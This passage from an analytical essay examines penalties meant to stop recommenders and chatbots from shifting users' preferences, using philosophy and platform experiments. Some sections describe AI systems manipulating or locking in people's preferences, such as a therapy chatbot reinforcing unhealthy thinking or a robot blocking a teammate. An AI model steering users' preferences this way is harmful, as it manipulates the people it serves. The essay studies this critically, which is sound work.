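The example in the 2024 paper is a therapy chatbot whose developers learn what Charlie wants from it now, then train it in simulated conversations to do well by that fixed standard over the long run. If Charlie currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will tend to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. A therapist who did this would be failing at the job, because therapy is usually meant to help the client see some things differently.

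Asking Charlie again a year later may not help. If the chatbot has kept him as he was, he will report the same preferences, and retraining on them will keep him that way. The result is worse for Bob if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. If he later happens to lose interest, the best policy by the original standard is to convert him back.

The three-part objective weakens this effect but may not remove it. Suppose each set of preferences scores a welcome reply at 1 and an unwelcome one at −1, and Charlie would have begun to question his thinking after a month without the chatbot. From then on, encouragement scores 1 under his initial preferences and −1 under his natural ones, while a challenge scores the reverse. At equal weights these two scores cancel out, so the total depends only on his current preferences, which favour more encouragement if the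 chatbot has been encouraging him all month. A long-horizon system could work to change his mind, but afterwards it would score the same per reply as before, so it would never make up the points it lost in the process.

A system can also lock in a person's tastes by preventing experiences that would change them. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked* in which a person and a robot make soup. The person can put onions in pots or carry plates of finished soup, and doing either job makes them like it more. Suppose they begin by caring only about plates and the team's score. While walking back across the kitchen, they notice an onion that they could easily drop into a pot on the way, which would help the score. A robot that goes by their initial preferences has a reason to block them. Moving a single onion would shift their preferences halfway towards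 onions, and they might then choose to spend more of the game on a job that their earlier self did not value. Blocking them keeps their tastes where they were but makes the team play worse.

### Derek the poet

Anchoring to initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that those preferences survive. The 2024 paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, though an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike being one.

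A system that scores everything by Derek's initial preferences would push him into poetry, because he wanted that, and then keep encouraging him to stay. But acting on those preferences would destroy them, and he would rate each further step at −10.

The natural baseline gives the same result. If the assistant did nothing, Derek would keep his ambition, so his natural preferences also favour poetry. Two of the scores in the three-part objective would favour poetry, and only his current unhappiness would count against it.

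A person's preferences can change a great deal without being penalized, because the penalty scores only the items the person chooses, and those items may still suit the old preferences. For instance, a feed of only pop might end a listener's remaining interest in jazz, while every song would still score well under the initial baseline.

### Aiming for preferences that stay put

Dean and Morgenstern make the comparison directly. Their score for a recommender at each step is

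pₜ · p₀

where pₜ is the user's preference vector now and p₀ is the one they started with. Both have length 1, so the score is 1 if the preferences have not moved and falls as they turn away. By this measure, making Derek a reluctant poet is a failure.

Dean and Morgenstern propose stationary preferences as a form of non-manipulation because they found engagement an unsatisfying goal. In their model, people's preferences move towards content they like, so a recommender can pick almost any item that a user mildly enjoys and repeat it until the user's taste converges on it. The recommender then gets excellent engagement while learning very little about the person. Dean and Morgenstern also show how a recommender could keep preferences stationary.

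Always recommending the item closest to the user's taste fails because, unless the item matches exactly, it pulls the taste towards itself, and the shortfall from a perfect score grows in proportion to the number of recommendations. One solution is to draw items at random from a mixture weighted so that the pulls balance. For example, if a listener's taste lies midway between two songs, 30 degrees from each, and the feed plays each song half the time, the taste stays in the middle in the long run. With such a mixture, the shortfall grows only with the logarithm of time, provided that the catalogue is rich enough, the initial preferences are known, and people become less impressionable as they go on listening.

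A designer can use the same mathematics to shift people's tastes. If the feed plays one of the songs 80 percent of the time, the listener's taste settles about 23 degrees towards it. Stationarity is the case in which the designer chooses the starting point as the target, and that choice needs a defence just as any other target would.

Penalizing preference change is easier to defend in this model than in life, because the model's preferences change only in response to what the system shows. Dean and Morgenstern ask what should happen if preferences also evolve through internal processes. Suppose a listener would gradually tire of pop whatever the feed played. To hold that taste fixed, the recommender would have to keep pulling it back, and a policy meant as non-interference would become a continual effort to prevent someone from changing. Such a policy might still be attractive on a news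 site whose owners want to avoid swaying votes, but for a teenager's music or an adult's view of themselves, it looks much more like lock-in than restraint.

### What a random feed measures

The natural baseline should handle the listener who is tiring of pop, because it shifts as their tastes do. In practice, though, the random feed used to approximate the natural path also influences their tastes, and how it does so depends on the platform's catalogue.

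In the listener example, the random feed brought pop to 0.9 and jazz to 0.4. If the platform had a much larger jazz collection, a random feed might instead bring pop to 0.7 and jazz to 0.9. Jazz would then total 1.2 + 1.1v and pop 1.0 + 1.7v, so pop would win only if v were above 0.33. The listener and their history would be unchanged. A company that wanted to push people towards some kind of content could make the push look more natural by acquiring more of that content.

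An even catalogue wouldn't solve this. In the 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues spread the content uniformly around the circle of possible preferences, and the random feed still drew users towards the attractor at 80 degrees. They caution that higher engagement at the stronger attractor, at 270 degrees, doesn't necessarily make it a desirable place to end up, and the same caution applies to the one at 80. Users began 50 degrees from the attractor at 80 and 140 degrees from the one at 270, so the "natural" direction may reflect little more than which attractor was nearer.

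A theoretical result also counts against treating random content as neutral. Dean and Morgenstern report that Jan Hązła and others (2019) studied a population in which everyone sees the same item at each step, chosen uniformly at random. Preferences follow the same rule as in Dean and Morgenstern's model, and in the long run the population almost surely splits into two opposed camps. This doesn't prove that Carroll and colleagues' baseline would polarize anyone, because the result concerns an infinite run of items shared by everyone, not a random feed that differs from person to person. But it does show that in at least one plausible model, random exposure itself has a strong and unwelcome effect.

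The 2024 paper measures influence against a system that does nothing rather than a random feed, so someone has to decide what doing nothing means. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues take it to mean showing ordinary news, reasoning that a feed ranked by upvotes would show that by default, but they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. The choice is even harder for a chatbot, because without it Charlie might have talked to a friend, searched the web or spoken to nobody, and each would have left him with different preferences.

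Even a perfect estimate of natural preferences wouldn't explain why they deserve any weight. Without recommenders, family, advertising and accident still shape people's tastes, sometimes badly. If natural preferences set the standard, a system can gain little credit for helping anyone improve on them, and the 2024 paper lists this as one of the baseline's weaknesses. Bostrom and Ord speculate that the common intuition in favour of "the natural" may come partly from status quo bias. If they are right, changing the baseline from initial preferences to natural ones replaces one kind of status quo with another.

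### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised their test for a different dispute, about whether safely raising human intelligence would have good consequences. Most people who expect bad consequences would also object to lowering intelligence. This commits them to the view that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. A quantity that can take many values usually has few such points, so it is up to those who reject both changes to explain why the present level is one of them. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

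A taste for jazz is a quantity of this kind. Anyone who adopts stationary preferences as a goal faces the test directly, because the score falls whichever way the taste moves. A designer who uses the shift penalty faces it when comparing users. With enough weight on the initial baseline, the objective favours whichever genre each person began with, pop or jazz, even if members of both groups would have been happier after a change. The designer needs to explain why so many different starting points should all be good ones.

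The reversal test gives a different result for conspiracy videos. Someone who objects to a feed that makes people more credulous will usually welcome one that makes them less credulous. That person does not think the present level of credulity is best, and so does not have to defend it. The test distinguishes two cases that the calculations treated alike, because whoever applies it has to judge the content.

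One possible reply is that no outside standard exists for comparing tastes, and that a person's present values will always look best when judged by those same values. Dean and Morgenstern's score has this property because it is highest at the initial preferences, whatever they are. But a committed conspiracy theorist could give the same reply, and so could the listener a year later, after falling in love with jazz. Because the reply supports every starting point equally, it doesn't help us decide which ones deserve protection.

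Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, depends on two meanings of "status quo": the present value of a quantity, and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. These correspond closely to the initial and natural baselines. In their example, a poison in the water supply threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy offsets it. Years later the poison clears, and intelligence is about to rise above its old level. Hardly anyone would want to damage people's brains to prevent that. They argue that this creates a strong presumption that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

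For the listener, the poison could be a new flatmate who plays pop all day, which makes a small taste for jazz start to fade. The feed adds enough jazz to hold the taste at 0.2. When the flatmate moves out, the same feed would make the taste grow. If the designer need not then take the jazz away, it is hard to see what was wrong with offering it in the first place. The argument fails at its first step for conspiracy videos, because few people would add them to a feed to stop someone's interest from fading.

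Bostrom and Ord accept that a defender of the status quo can sometimes meet the burden. One way is to show that something has already tuned the quantity, as evolution probably tuned the size of the heart relative to the body. A sixty-year-old who has tried most kinds of music and settled on pop has done some tuning, but the penalty treats them the same as a sixteen-year-old who has barely heard jazz. Another way is to point to the difficulties of the transition. These are trivial for a change in musical taste, but someone who drifts away from a religion may lose friends and family.

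Another answer is risk, which Carroll and colleagues rely on when they defend the penalty as caution. Bostrom and Ord respond to arguments of this kind that unexpected benefits are also possible, so uncertainty favours the status quo only where the expected losses are larger than the expected gains.

A long-horizon recommender is trained to increase engagement, so the preference shifts it produces are not a random sample of the ways a person could change. This is the best answer to the reversal test, because it doesn't assume that present tastes are good. But it supports something narrower than the penalty, which also discourages shifts unrelated to profit. It also depends on evidence that deployed systems steer users towards profitable shifts, and that evidence is still thin.

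The reversal test deals only with consequences, so it has no bearing on whether changing someone by deception is wrong in itself. Bostrom and Ord also say that it is less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. The test therefore works better against a penalty that keeps out jazz than against one that stops a system from remaking a person's outlook, and supporters of a penalty fear such large changes most.

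### Reasons to protect what people already value

Some defenders will say that the test is irrelevant, because a person's preferences deserve respect as that person's own, even if they are not the best available. Nobody has to prove that their religion or taste in music is optimal before they can object to a company altering it. On this view the designer need not be biased, since the designer does not claim that present tastes are better.

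People's ownership of their preferences is a good reason not to change those preferences without their knowledge, but a weaker reason for using either baseline. Once the listener has come to love jazz, that taste is as much theirs as the old one was, and a system that goes by initial preferences overrides it in favour of preferences they no longer have. The natural baseline is even odder, because it gives weight to preferences the person may never have had. If ownership is what matters, the obvious course is to ask people before changing their preferences and to respect the preferences they end up with.

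Another defence of penalties is that some changes are hard to undo. A listener whose feed sticks to pop today can still discover jazz next year, but someone who has spent a year absorbing conspiracy theories may not return to their earlier views. The experiment on X described earlier gives this some support, since switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effect on people's opinions. It makes sense to risk a temporary error to avoid a permanent one.

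But keeping people's preferences as they are can also have permanent effects. If the chatbot has locked Charlie into his current preferences, he will keep asking for the same treatment and lose years in which he might have recovered. Irreversibility is a reason to go slowly and keep other options open, but it favours the present state only when staying there preserves the option to change later.

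The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offers the most direct defence of the status quo in the essay *Rescuing Conservatism*. Cohen argues that people have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat more valuable, because they care about the thing itself and not only about how much value it has. Someone may also value a thing for its place in their own life, and so keep a worn-out table because their family has always eaten at it.

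The listener example leaves this out. The jazz feed raises the combined value of pop and jazz from 1.2 to 1.8, but the listener's love of pop falls from 1.0 to 0.6, and they may also lose an attachment to the songs of their school years or to the friends they heard them with. Cohen's view explains why someone could regret that loss while correctly judging that the total has risen. Bostrom and Ord allow for such attachments. They describe an experiment in which researchers gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, and about 90 percent declined to swap. They do not count this as a clear case of bias, because the students may have grown fond of what they had, and fondness need not be irrational.

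Cohen's argument gives a designer a reason to hesitate before displacing an old love, though a large enough gain can outweigh it. The argument covers only things that have value, so it doesn't protect Charlie's unhealthy thinking or Bob's conspiracy theories, whereas a baseline protects whatever was there when the measurement began. Cohen's argument also applies to new attachments as soon as they exist. Once the listener loves jazz, that love is worth conserving too, but the initial baseline will still score it at 0.2.

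## The objection that penalties stop people discovering things

A penalty that keeps jazz out of a pop listener's feed may prevent the listener from finding out whether they like it. This objection differs from the charge of status quo bias, because a critic can accept that people's present tastes deserve protection and still point out that people do not fully know what those tastes are.

Economists usually assume that people know their own preferences. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, instead model people who have to try things to learn what they like. Trying something new means giving up something they already enjoy, so their choices eventually settle, though not always on what would suit them best. They are least likely to learn about things that are rare or expensive, or that they expect to dislike. The theory also predicts that people become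 more pessimistic about untried goods over time. One reason is that someone who expects too much of a film watches it and corrects the mistake, while someone who expects too little skips it and never finds out.

In the online experiment in *Preference discovery* (2025), participants chose repeatedly among fictitious goods. The experimenters had set each good's value, which participants could only guess at first. Participants learned most of their preferences but not all, and they tried fewer new goods as the rounds went on. A recommender can make it much easier to try things, since a bad clip wastes only a few seconds, and critics fear that a penalty would remove this advantage.

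John Stuart Mill made an older case for discovery in *On Liberty* (1859), which defends "experiments of living". He argued that people have to try different ways of life to find out what those ways are worth, and that customs that suited others may not suit them. He compared the problem to buying shoes, which fit only if they are made to measure or the customer has a whole warehouse to choose from. A streaming catalogue offers a similarly wide choice. But Mill defended experiments that people choose for themselves, and had little respect for anyone who let the world choose for them. His argument therefore supports access to unfamiliar things more clearly than it supports a recommender that promotes them.

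Some tastes also take time to form. According to *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), several studies have found that people like music more as it becomes less familiar, up to a point, and then like it less. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro and Gómez (2022) gave 110 people in Southern Europe daily recommendations of varied electronic music for 12 weeks. Most had not known or liked the genre much before. Participants became more curious about it and more open to listening to it. Tracking their attitudes over that period comes closer to measuring lasting taste than counting plays does. However, people can become more open to a genre without liking it more, and the recommendations weakened positive associations with the genre as well as negative ones.

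### Learning a taste or acquiring one

Finding out that one already likes something is different from coming to like it. In an example from debates about AI alignment, a cooking AI suggests an exotic recipe to someone who doubts it will be good but then loves the dish. This person's tastes need not have changed. But someone who hates coffee at first and enjoys it after a few months has acquired a new taste.

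A model that infers preferences from choices will treat discovering a preference and acquiring one alike. Suppose one person enjoys their usual dish at 0.5 and would always have enjoyed an exotic dish at 0.9, but expected to enjoy it at only 0.1. Under the choice rule with β = 1, their chance of picking the exotic dish is 40 percent before they taste it and 60 percent afterwards. A second person, who would at first have enjoyed it at only 0.1 but slowly acquired the taste, has the same chances before and after. In both cases the model infers that a preference rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

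The penalty then applies to both. With equal weights, the exotic dish scores 0.9 under current preferences and 0.1 under initial ones. It also scores 0.1 under natural preferences if the doubter would never have come across it in a random feed. The total is 1.1, against 1.5 for the usual dish, so the AI is penalized for giving the doubter information and does better by never suggesting the recipe. If the scores reflected what the doubter would have enjoyed all along, the exotic dish would win by 2.7 to 1.5.

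The ideal baseline that Carroll and colleagues describe is a person who can see everything available. This baseline avoids most of the problem, because that person would already know that they like the dish. The natural score would be 0.9, and the dish would win by 1.9 to 1.5. The problem arises when a random feed replaces that person. If a topic makes up one in 10,000 of the clips in a catalogue, 150 random clips have about a 1.5 percent chance of including any on that topic. The random feed therefore leaves most rare tastes undiscovered, and the penalty counts them as departures from what is natural.

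Designers could try to distinguish learning from change by looking at how ratings develop over time. Someone who already had the taste should give a high rating the first time, while someone acquiring it should start with low ratings that rise slowly. Clicks are poor evidence for this because people click before they have the experience, whereas they rate it afterwards. Even good ratings would leave some cases unclear. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people have fixed preferences, whereas some psychologists think people often construct their preferences while choosing, in which case there may have been no earlier taste to discover. The objection still applies, because the penalty is the same whichever account is right.

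Acquired tastes are harder for a system to help people discover. A myopic system stops recommending a difficult genre because the first few plays score badly. Only a long-horizon system has an incentive to keep recommending it, and a penalty strong enough to stop the system from profiting by changing people will usually remove that incentive too.

### Do recommenders help people discover things?

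How much discovery a penalty would prevent depends on how much recommenders provide now. Most experiments measure what the system shows (exposure) or what people play (consumption), and very few measure lasting taste.

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues report a randomized experiment on Spotify that tested whether personalized recommendations make people's listening more or less varied. They split 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the app into two groups. For two weeks in 2019, both groups saw a shelf of ten podcasts on the app's home screen. A neural network chose the podcasts for one group, based mainly on each person's music history. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their own age, gender and country.

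Personalization raised the number of people who tried a podcast by 36 percent and the number of streams by 29 percent. It also made each person's listening narrower. Holtz and colleagues measured variety by entropy:

entropy = −Σ s ln s

where s is the share of a person's streams in each category, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who listens to only one category scores 0, and someone who divides their time equally between two scores 0.69. Among people who streamed anything, average entropy was about 11.5 percent lower with personalized recommendations. An estimate restricted to people who would have listened in either group gave almost the same figure. So personalization helped more people discover podcasts, but each of them sampled a narrower range. Variety and discovery can move in opposite directions.

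This measured consumption, but Holtz and colleagues also followed the users for about eleven weeks after the trial. The differences shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared, so there is little sign of a lasting change in taste. However, users' exposure was limited, because the shelf disappeared as soon as they streamed or followed a podcast.

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied a much larger sample without an experiment. They analyzed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million people in July 2019 and scored variety by how similar each person's songs were to one another. The music that algorithms chose was usually less varied than the music people chose themselves. People whose listening became more varied over a year also came to rely less on algorithms. These are correlations in what people played,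 and Anderson and colleagues note that people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same.

They also ran a one-week randomized test on 540,000 users of the free service. Ranking songs by relevance to the listener instead of by popularity increased plays by 26 percent among people with narrow tastes and by 10 percent among people with broad ones. That explains why a company would favour this ranking, but the test did not measure whether it narrows anyone's taste.

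Newer evidence from Netflix points the other way. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day experiment on about 8.5 million subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received every improvement Netflix made during the experiment. The improvements increased viewing hours by 0.37 percent and the number of different titles people played by 1.2 percent. Recommendations and plays shifted from the most popular 5 percent of titles towards moderately popular ones, with little change for the least popular half.

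The Netflix experiment measured what people were shown and what they watched, but watching a new title doesn't necessarily mean finding a new interest. Someone who starts a fifth crime drama hasn't discovered anything about their tastes. Still, the result counts against the idea that better engagement-driven recommendations must narrow what people watch.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, 2026) come closer to measuring interests that last. They used a language model to summarize the interests in a user's watch history and propose new topics related to them. For each request, their system picked one existing interest and one new topic at random, found matching videos and passed them to the usual ranking model. In a live trial of more than 30 days on a video platform with billions of users, the number of topics people engaged with rose by 0.04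 percent, and the number of people with several lasting topics by 0.03 percent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method turns chance discoveries into long-term interests. A trial of this length gives only weak support for that, and it measured whether people kept watching, not whether they valued the new interest. The ranking model showed videos from the new topics 41 percent less often than videos from existing interests, but people were 13.6 percent more likely to watch the new-topic videos when they appeared. The model may rank new topics too low, or it may have shown only the most promising of the new videos.

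### When the system makes the discovery

Sometimes the recommender learns something about a person whose tastes have not changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a week-long experiment in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Each treated user received at most one boosted clip, while a typical user is served about 400 videos a day. The treated group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent compared with the control group and was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks later.

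Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity entertainment, so it lacked the evidence to correct this mistake until the boosted clip supplied it. They support this with data on what the platform showed and what people played, but they cannot fully rule out that the users themselves changed. Some of the numbers are also hard to explain. Only 18 percent of the treated group saw a reminder, which implies that late-night use nearly doubled among people who saw one because of the boost. The share of recommendations that went to games also rose by almost 4 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for celebrity entertainment.

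If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender found tastes that people already had. A penalty based on choices could still record a preference shift, because people began watching different things. But this case also gives a reason not to assume that every discovery is a benefit, since a campaign meant to send people to bed kept them up later and nobody asked them whether they were glad.

### Comparing penalties with ordinary feeds

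Supporters of a penalty can reply that critics compare a penalized recommender with an ideal that no platform offers. If ordinary recommenders already narrow what people see, people may lose little by using a penalized one. The Spotify experiment and the sleep campaign support this reply, while the Netflix and Google results count against it. None of these experiments included a penalized feed, so they cannot show what a penalty would add or take away.

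A penalty does not restore variety by itself. Take the myopic feed that showed Alice only cooking. After a month, her taste for cooking stands at 0.98 and her taste for history at 0.13. Her initial preferences add 0.9 and 0.6 to these scores, and her natural ones add about 0.3 and 0.2. The totals are about 2.2 for cooking and 0.9 for history, so the feed still picks cooking. The penalized objective scores each clip separately, with no bonus for variety, so Alice's feed would stay as narrow as it was without the penalty, and she would discover no less than before.

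The objection is strongest for platforms that already have good tools for discovery, because a penalty could prevent much more discovery there. The topics that Wang and colleagues generate, for example, are new by design, so they would tend to score badly under users' initial preferences.

### Varying the feed without steering it

A designer might avoid some of this loss by separating exploration from the part of the system that maximizes engagement. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) treats exploration as a separate layer with its own control. In one configuration, turning the layer on reduced the similarity of items within a list from 0.34 to 0.26 and raised a measure of unexpectedness from 0.67 to 0.73. Standard methods produced much more relevant lists. The similarity and unexpectedness figures also describe only what people are shown.

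In principle, a system could include such a layer and still be penalized for steering people, provided the baseline included the layer too. Suppose one item in twenty comes from a random draw that the engagement objective cannot influence, and the designer simulates the natural path with the same draws. If a draw introduces the doubter to the exotic dish, their natural preferences will include it, and the dish will beat the usual one by 1.9 to 1.5, as it did under the ideal baseline. A taste that only the engagement-driven part of the feed would produce still counts as a departure.

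Drawing uniformly at random from billions of items will rarely turn up anything a person likes. Drawing from related topics works better, but it gives influence to whoever defines "related". A single draw also does little to help someone acquire a taste. A designer could instead commit the system to recommending ten jazz pieces over a month, however the listener responds, so that it cannot adjust the sequence to increase engagement. More novelty also stops being useful to people at some point. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) examines that point, which can come before the usual performance measures collapse.

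In the sleep campaign, the platform boosted at most one clip per person, but if Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender learned from the response and changed what it showed for weeks. An exploration layer is no longer separate once the rest of the system trains on its results. The penalty would have to cover those later recommendations too, because the system could start steering people again through them.

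### A trial that would measure the loss

A platform could measure the loss directly by randomly assigning people to its ordinary feed, a penalized feed, or a penalized feed with an exploration layer. The main outcome would be the number of new interests that people keep and later endorse. A topic would count as a new interest if it was missing from the person's history over the previous year and they did not mention it in a survey at the start. The survey matters because someone who seems to discover jazz may have listened to it for years on another service.

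After six months, everyone would move to the same feed for three more months, because people might otherwise keep watching a topic only because their group's feed kept supplying it. Researchers would count an interest as kept if people still searched for it or chose it when the common feed offered it. They would then ask whether people were glad to have the interest, and whether they had picked up any they regretted. A penalty that kept people from a few pleasures but also from many bad habits might still be worth having. The feeds would already have influenced the people answering, so the trial could not settle whether their later judgement is the right one to use.

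The experiment would not need to be unusually large. Suppose 10 percent of people on the ordinary feed gain an interest that they keep and endorse, compared with 9 percent on the penalized feed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 13,500 people per group to answer the final survey. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would take about 1.4 million per group. If the platform also asked people to rate each topic the first time they tried it, researchers could estimate how many of the interests missing from the penalized group were tastes that people already had.

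## The objection that designers decide whose preferences are authentic

A trial could measure how many interests a penalty keeps people from developing, but not how much those interests matter compared with what people enjoy now. The designer of a working recommender decides that by choosing numbers that users never see. Critics call this paternalistic and object that it lets the designer decide which preferences are authentic.

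### Whether a penalty is paternalistic

*Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* (Kniess 2021) takes the usual philosophical definition of paternalism from Gerald Dworkin. That definition requires interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent and for their own good. Most users of a penalized feed would not know about the penalty, so they would usually not have consented to it. It is less clear that the penalty interferes with anyone, or that designers would adopt it for the user's own good.

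A shift penalty restrains the system without removing any of the user's options. A listener whose feed leaves out jazz can still search for it. Kniess distinguishes hard paternalism, which takes choices away, from soft paternalism, which pushes people towards one choice while leaving the others open with a small burden attached. Forcibly stopping a mountaineer from climbing is hard paternalism, while requiring the climber to buy insurance is soft. By this standard, a shift penalty is at most soft paternalism.

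But the listener's own clicks would have brought more jazz, and the penalized system holds it back. Searching is also a poor substitute for someone who has never heard of the genre. Whether this is interference depends on what the person wants at the time. Before the listener has any taste for jazz, leaving it out is like a bookseller not mentioning a novel, which hardly interferes with anyone. But after Alice's month of sport clips, the penalized system would steer her back to cooking, overriding a preference she has now in favour of others she does not have. In Kniess's terms this is ends paternalism, which guides people towards goals they do not share, and it needs more justification than helping them reach their own.

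Whether a penalty is paternalistic also depends on its motive. An opt-out rule for organ donation steers people's choices, but Kniess points out that it is not paternalistic, because it benefits somebody else. A news platform that penalized shifts in political views to avoid swaying an election could be defended in the same way. Carroll and colleagues mainly want to stop systems from manipulating people. Nobody would accuse a salesman of interfering with his customers by giving up a dishonest sales technique, even if he did it for their sake. But this defence covers only the shifts that manipulation would have caused. The penalty also discourages changes that users would have welcomed, and a designer who justifies this as being for the users' own good is being paternalistic.

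Being paternalistic does not make the penalty wrong. Few people object to seat-belt laws, which are also paternalistic and are much harder to avoid than a recommendation. The more serious complaint is that designers judge whose preferences are authentic when they build the penalty.

### Where the designer's judgement enters

Designers make this decision most obviously when they set the baseline. Besides choosing between initial and natural preferences, they have to decide which moment counts as initial. Carroll and colleagues try to use each user's first arrival at the platform, because earlier recommenders may already have pushed some users to extremes. That baseline protects the tastes Alice had at fourteen if she joined then, or, if she joined at forty, the tastes she had acquired from other platforms and four decades of ordinary life.

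The designer also chooses how to measure distance, and Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace their comparison of engagement scores. Suppose a listener's tastes start at 1.0 for pop and 0.8 for jazz. A feed of only pop leaves pop at 1.0 and reduces jazz to 0.1. A feed of half pop and half jazz raises them to 1.1 and 1.0. Carroll and colleagues' measure gives a shift of zero for the pop feed, because every song it plays is worth as much to the listener as before, and 0.15 per song for the mixed feed. The straight-line distance between the old and new tastes reverses this ranking, at 0.7 for the pop feed and about 0.2 for the mixed one.

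The designer also chooses whether to average across users. Carroll and colleagues' distances can be negative, so a shift of 5 in one person cancels out if a hundred others each score −0.05. A designer who cares about the worst-affected users would have to report their scores separately.

The weights determine whose current tastes the system follows, and no fact about the people involved determines which weights are right. If both baselines have weight v, the objective sends Alice back to cooking after her month of sport when v exceeds about 0.31. It sends the earlier listener, whose jazz feed has brought jazz to 1.2 and pop to 0.6, back to pop when v exceeds about 0.46. At 0.4 the system therefore overrides Alice's current taste but follows the listener's, and at 0.5 it overrides both.

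The choice rule, which connects what people pick to what they prefer, is to some extent a technical matter. Carroll and colleagues argue that some such assumption is nearly unavoidable, because otherwise a model would have to learn both how people choose and how their preferences change from the same record of picks. Poor predictions can show that a rule is wrong, but two rules can predict equally well and still give different answers about whether a preference has changed. Suppose Alice used to choose cooking over sport 79 times in 100 and now does so 57 times. If she acts on her preferences as predictably as before, the gap between her two tastes has shrunk from 1.3 to 0.3, and the penalty may apply. If she has only become more careless about what she taps, the gap is still 1.3 and there is no preference change to penalize.

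Finally, the designer decides which traits to track and how finely to categorize them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that recommenders also affect moods, beliefs and behaviour, but their penalty covers only preferences, so a feed that made Alice anxious without changing her tastes would incur no penalty. And if the model represents interest in politics with a single number, someone who moves from moderate to extreme politics with the same enthusiasm does not appear to have changed.

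A company could pass some of these decisions to its users, for example by letting them vote on the weights. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) discusses such methods as part of social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It concludes that designers who use them must still make consequential normative choices, partly because someone must first decide whose preferences count. If users voted on the weights, the company would also still choose the baseline, the distance measure and the wording of the question.

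### What makes a preference someone's own

Designers might be able to defend their decisions better if they could apply an accepted account of authenticity, but philosophers disagree about what makes a preference authentic. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* looks at the desires people have about their own desires. On this view, a desire is a person's own if they want it to move them to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving, while a willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it.

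A taste formed by a feed can pass Frankfurt's test. If Alice is glad to have become a sports fan, her taste passes even if a recommender made her one to increase its score. If she watches every night but wishes she didn't want to, the taste fails, even though her clicks look the same. The account's weakness is that a feed can shape higher-order desires too. Months of clips about successful entrepreneurs might make someone want to work eighty hours a week and also want to be the sort of person who wants that. Both the ambition and the attitude that supports it would then pass the test.

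John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) focuses on whether the person resisted the desire's development, or would have resisted if they had paid attention to the process. Christman also requires that this reflection be minimally rational, free of self-deception and not inhibited by anything. To apply this to Alice, one could show her the log of what the feed served her and why. She might not mind, or she might be furious to learn that it showed her sport because sports fans watch longer.

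Of the main accounts, this one fits the worry about manipulation best, because under it a taste can be inauthentic even if the person enjoys it. But it is hard to put into practice. A company cannot interview every user about every taste, so it would have to predict who would have objected, and that prediction would be one more estimate from the designer's model. Alice also already likes sport by the time she reads the log, which may make her more forgiving than she would have been a month earlier.

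Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. A process the person is not aware of adjusts the preference to what is available, and this eases the frustration of wanting something out of reach. Elster distinguishes it from learning and from a deliberate effort to change one's desires.

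A feed largely determines what seems to be available, so it could produce many adaptive preferences. The simulated users in the 2022 study closely resemble Elster's fox, since they move towards whatever preferences the expected slates will satisfy. Alice's case is less certain. Her interest in history faded because the feed never showed her any, but she may never have felt frustrated about that. One possible test is to bring the missing option back and see whether the desire returns, as it should if it had only adapted to the option's absence. The test would be inconclusive for Alice, because under the mere-exposure rule new history clips would raise her interest whatever had caused it to fall.

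Adaptive preferences also count against the penalty, since people often adapt before they open an app. Kniess discusses an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's early work in which women internalize unfair gender roles to avoid stigma. A policy that serves existing preferences helps reproduce the unjust conditions that formed them. The initial baseline does the same if the feed might otherwise have interested such a woman in a career she had ruled out.

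Donald Bruckner defends many of these preferences in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). Someone who cannot afford to travel and comes to love walking near home has adapted to circumstances, but the new preference need not be irrational or second-rate. For Bruckner, whether such a preference is worth pursuing depends on whether the person endorses it. That seems right about the walker, but it would also vindicate a viewer who came to love what a platform's small catalogue happened to offer. Endorsement alone does not distinguish the two cases, even though the platform controls what is available and may profit when people adapt to it, while nobody made travel expensive in order to produce keen walkers.

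Suppose three people all end up with Alice's current tastes, 0.7 for sport and 0.2 for cooking. One is happy to be a fan and does not mind how it happened. Another is happy but would have objected to the process, and the third wishes the craving for sport would go away. Frankfurt's account counts the taste as authentic in the first two people, and Christman's counts it as authentic only in the first. The penalty is the same for all three if they started from the same preferences, because it uses none of the facts these accounts depend on.

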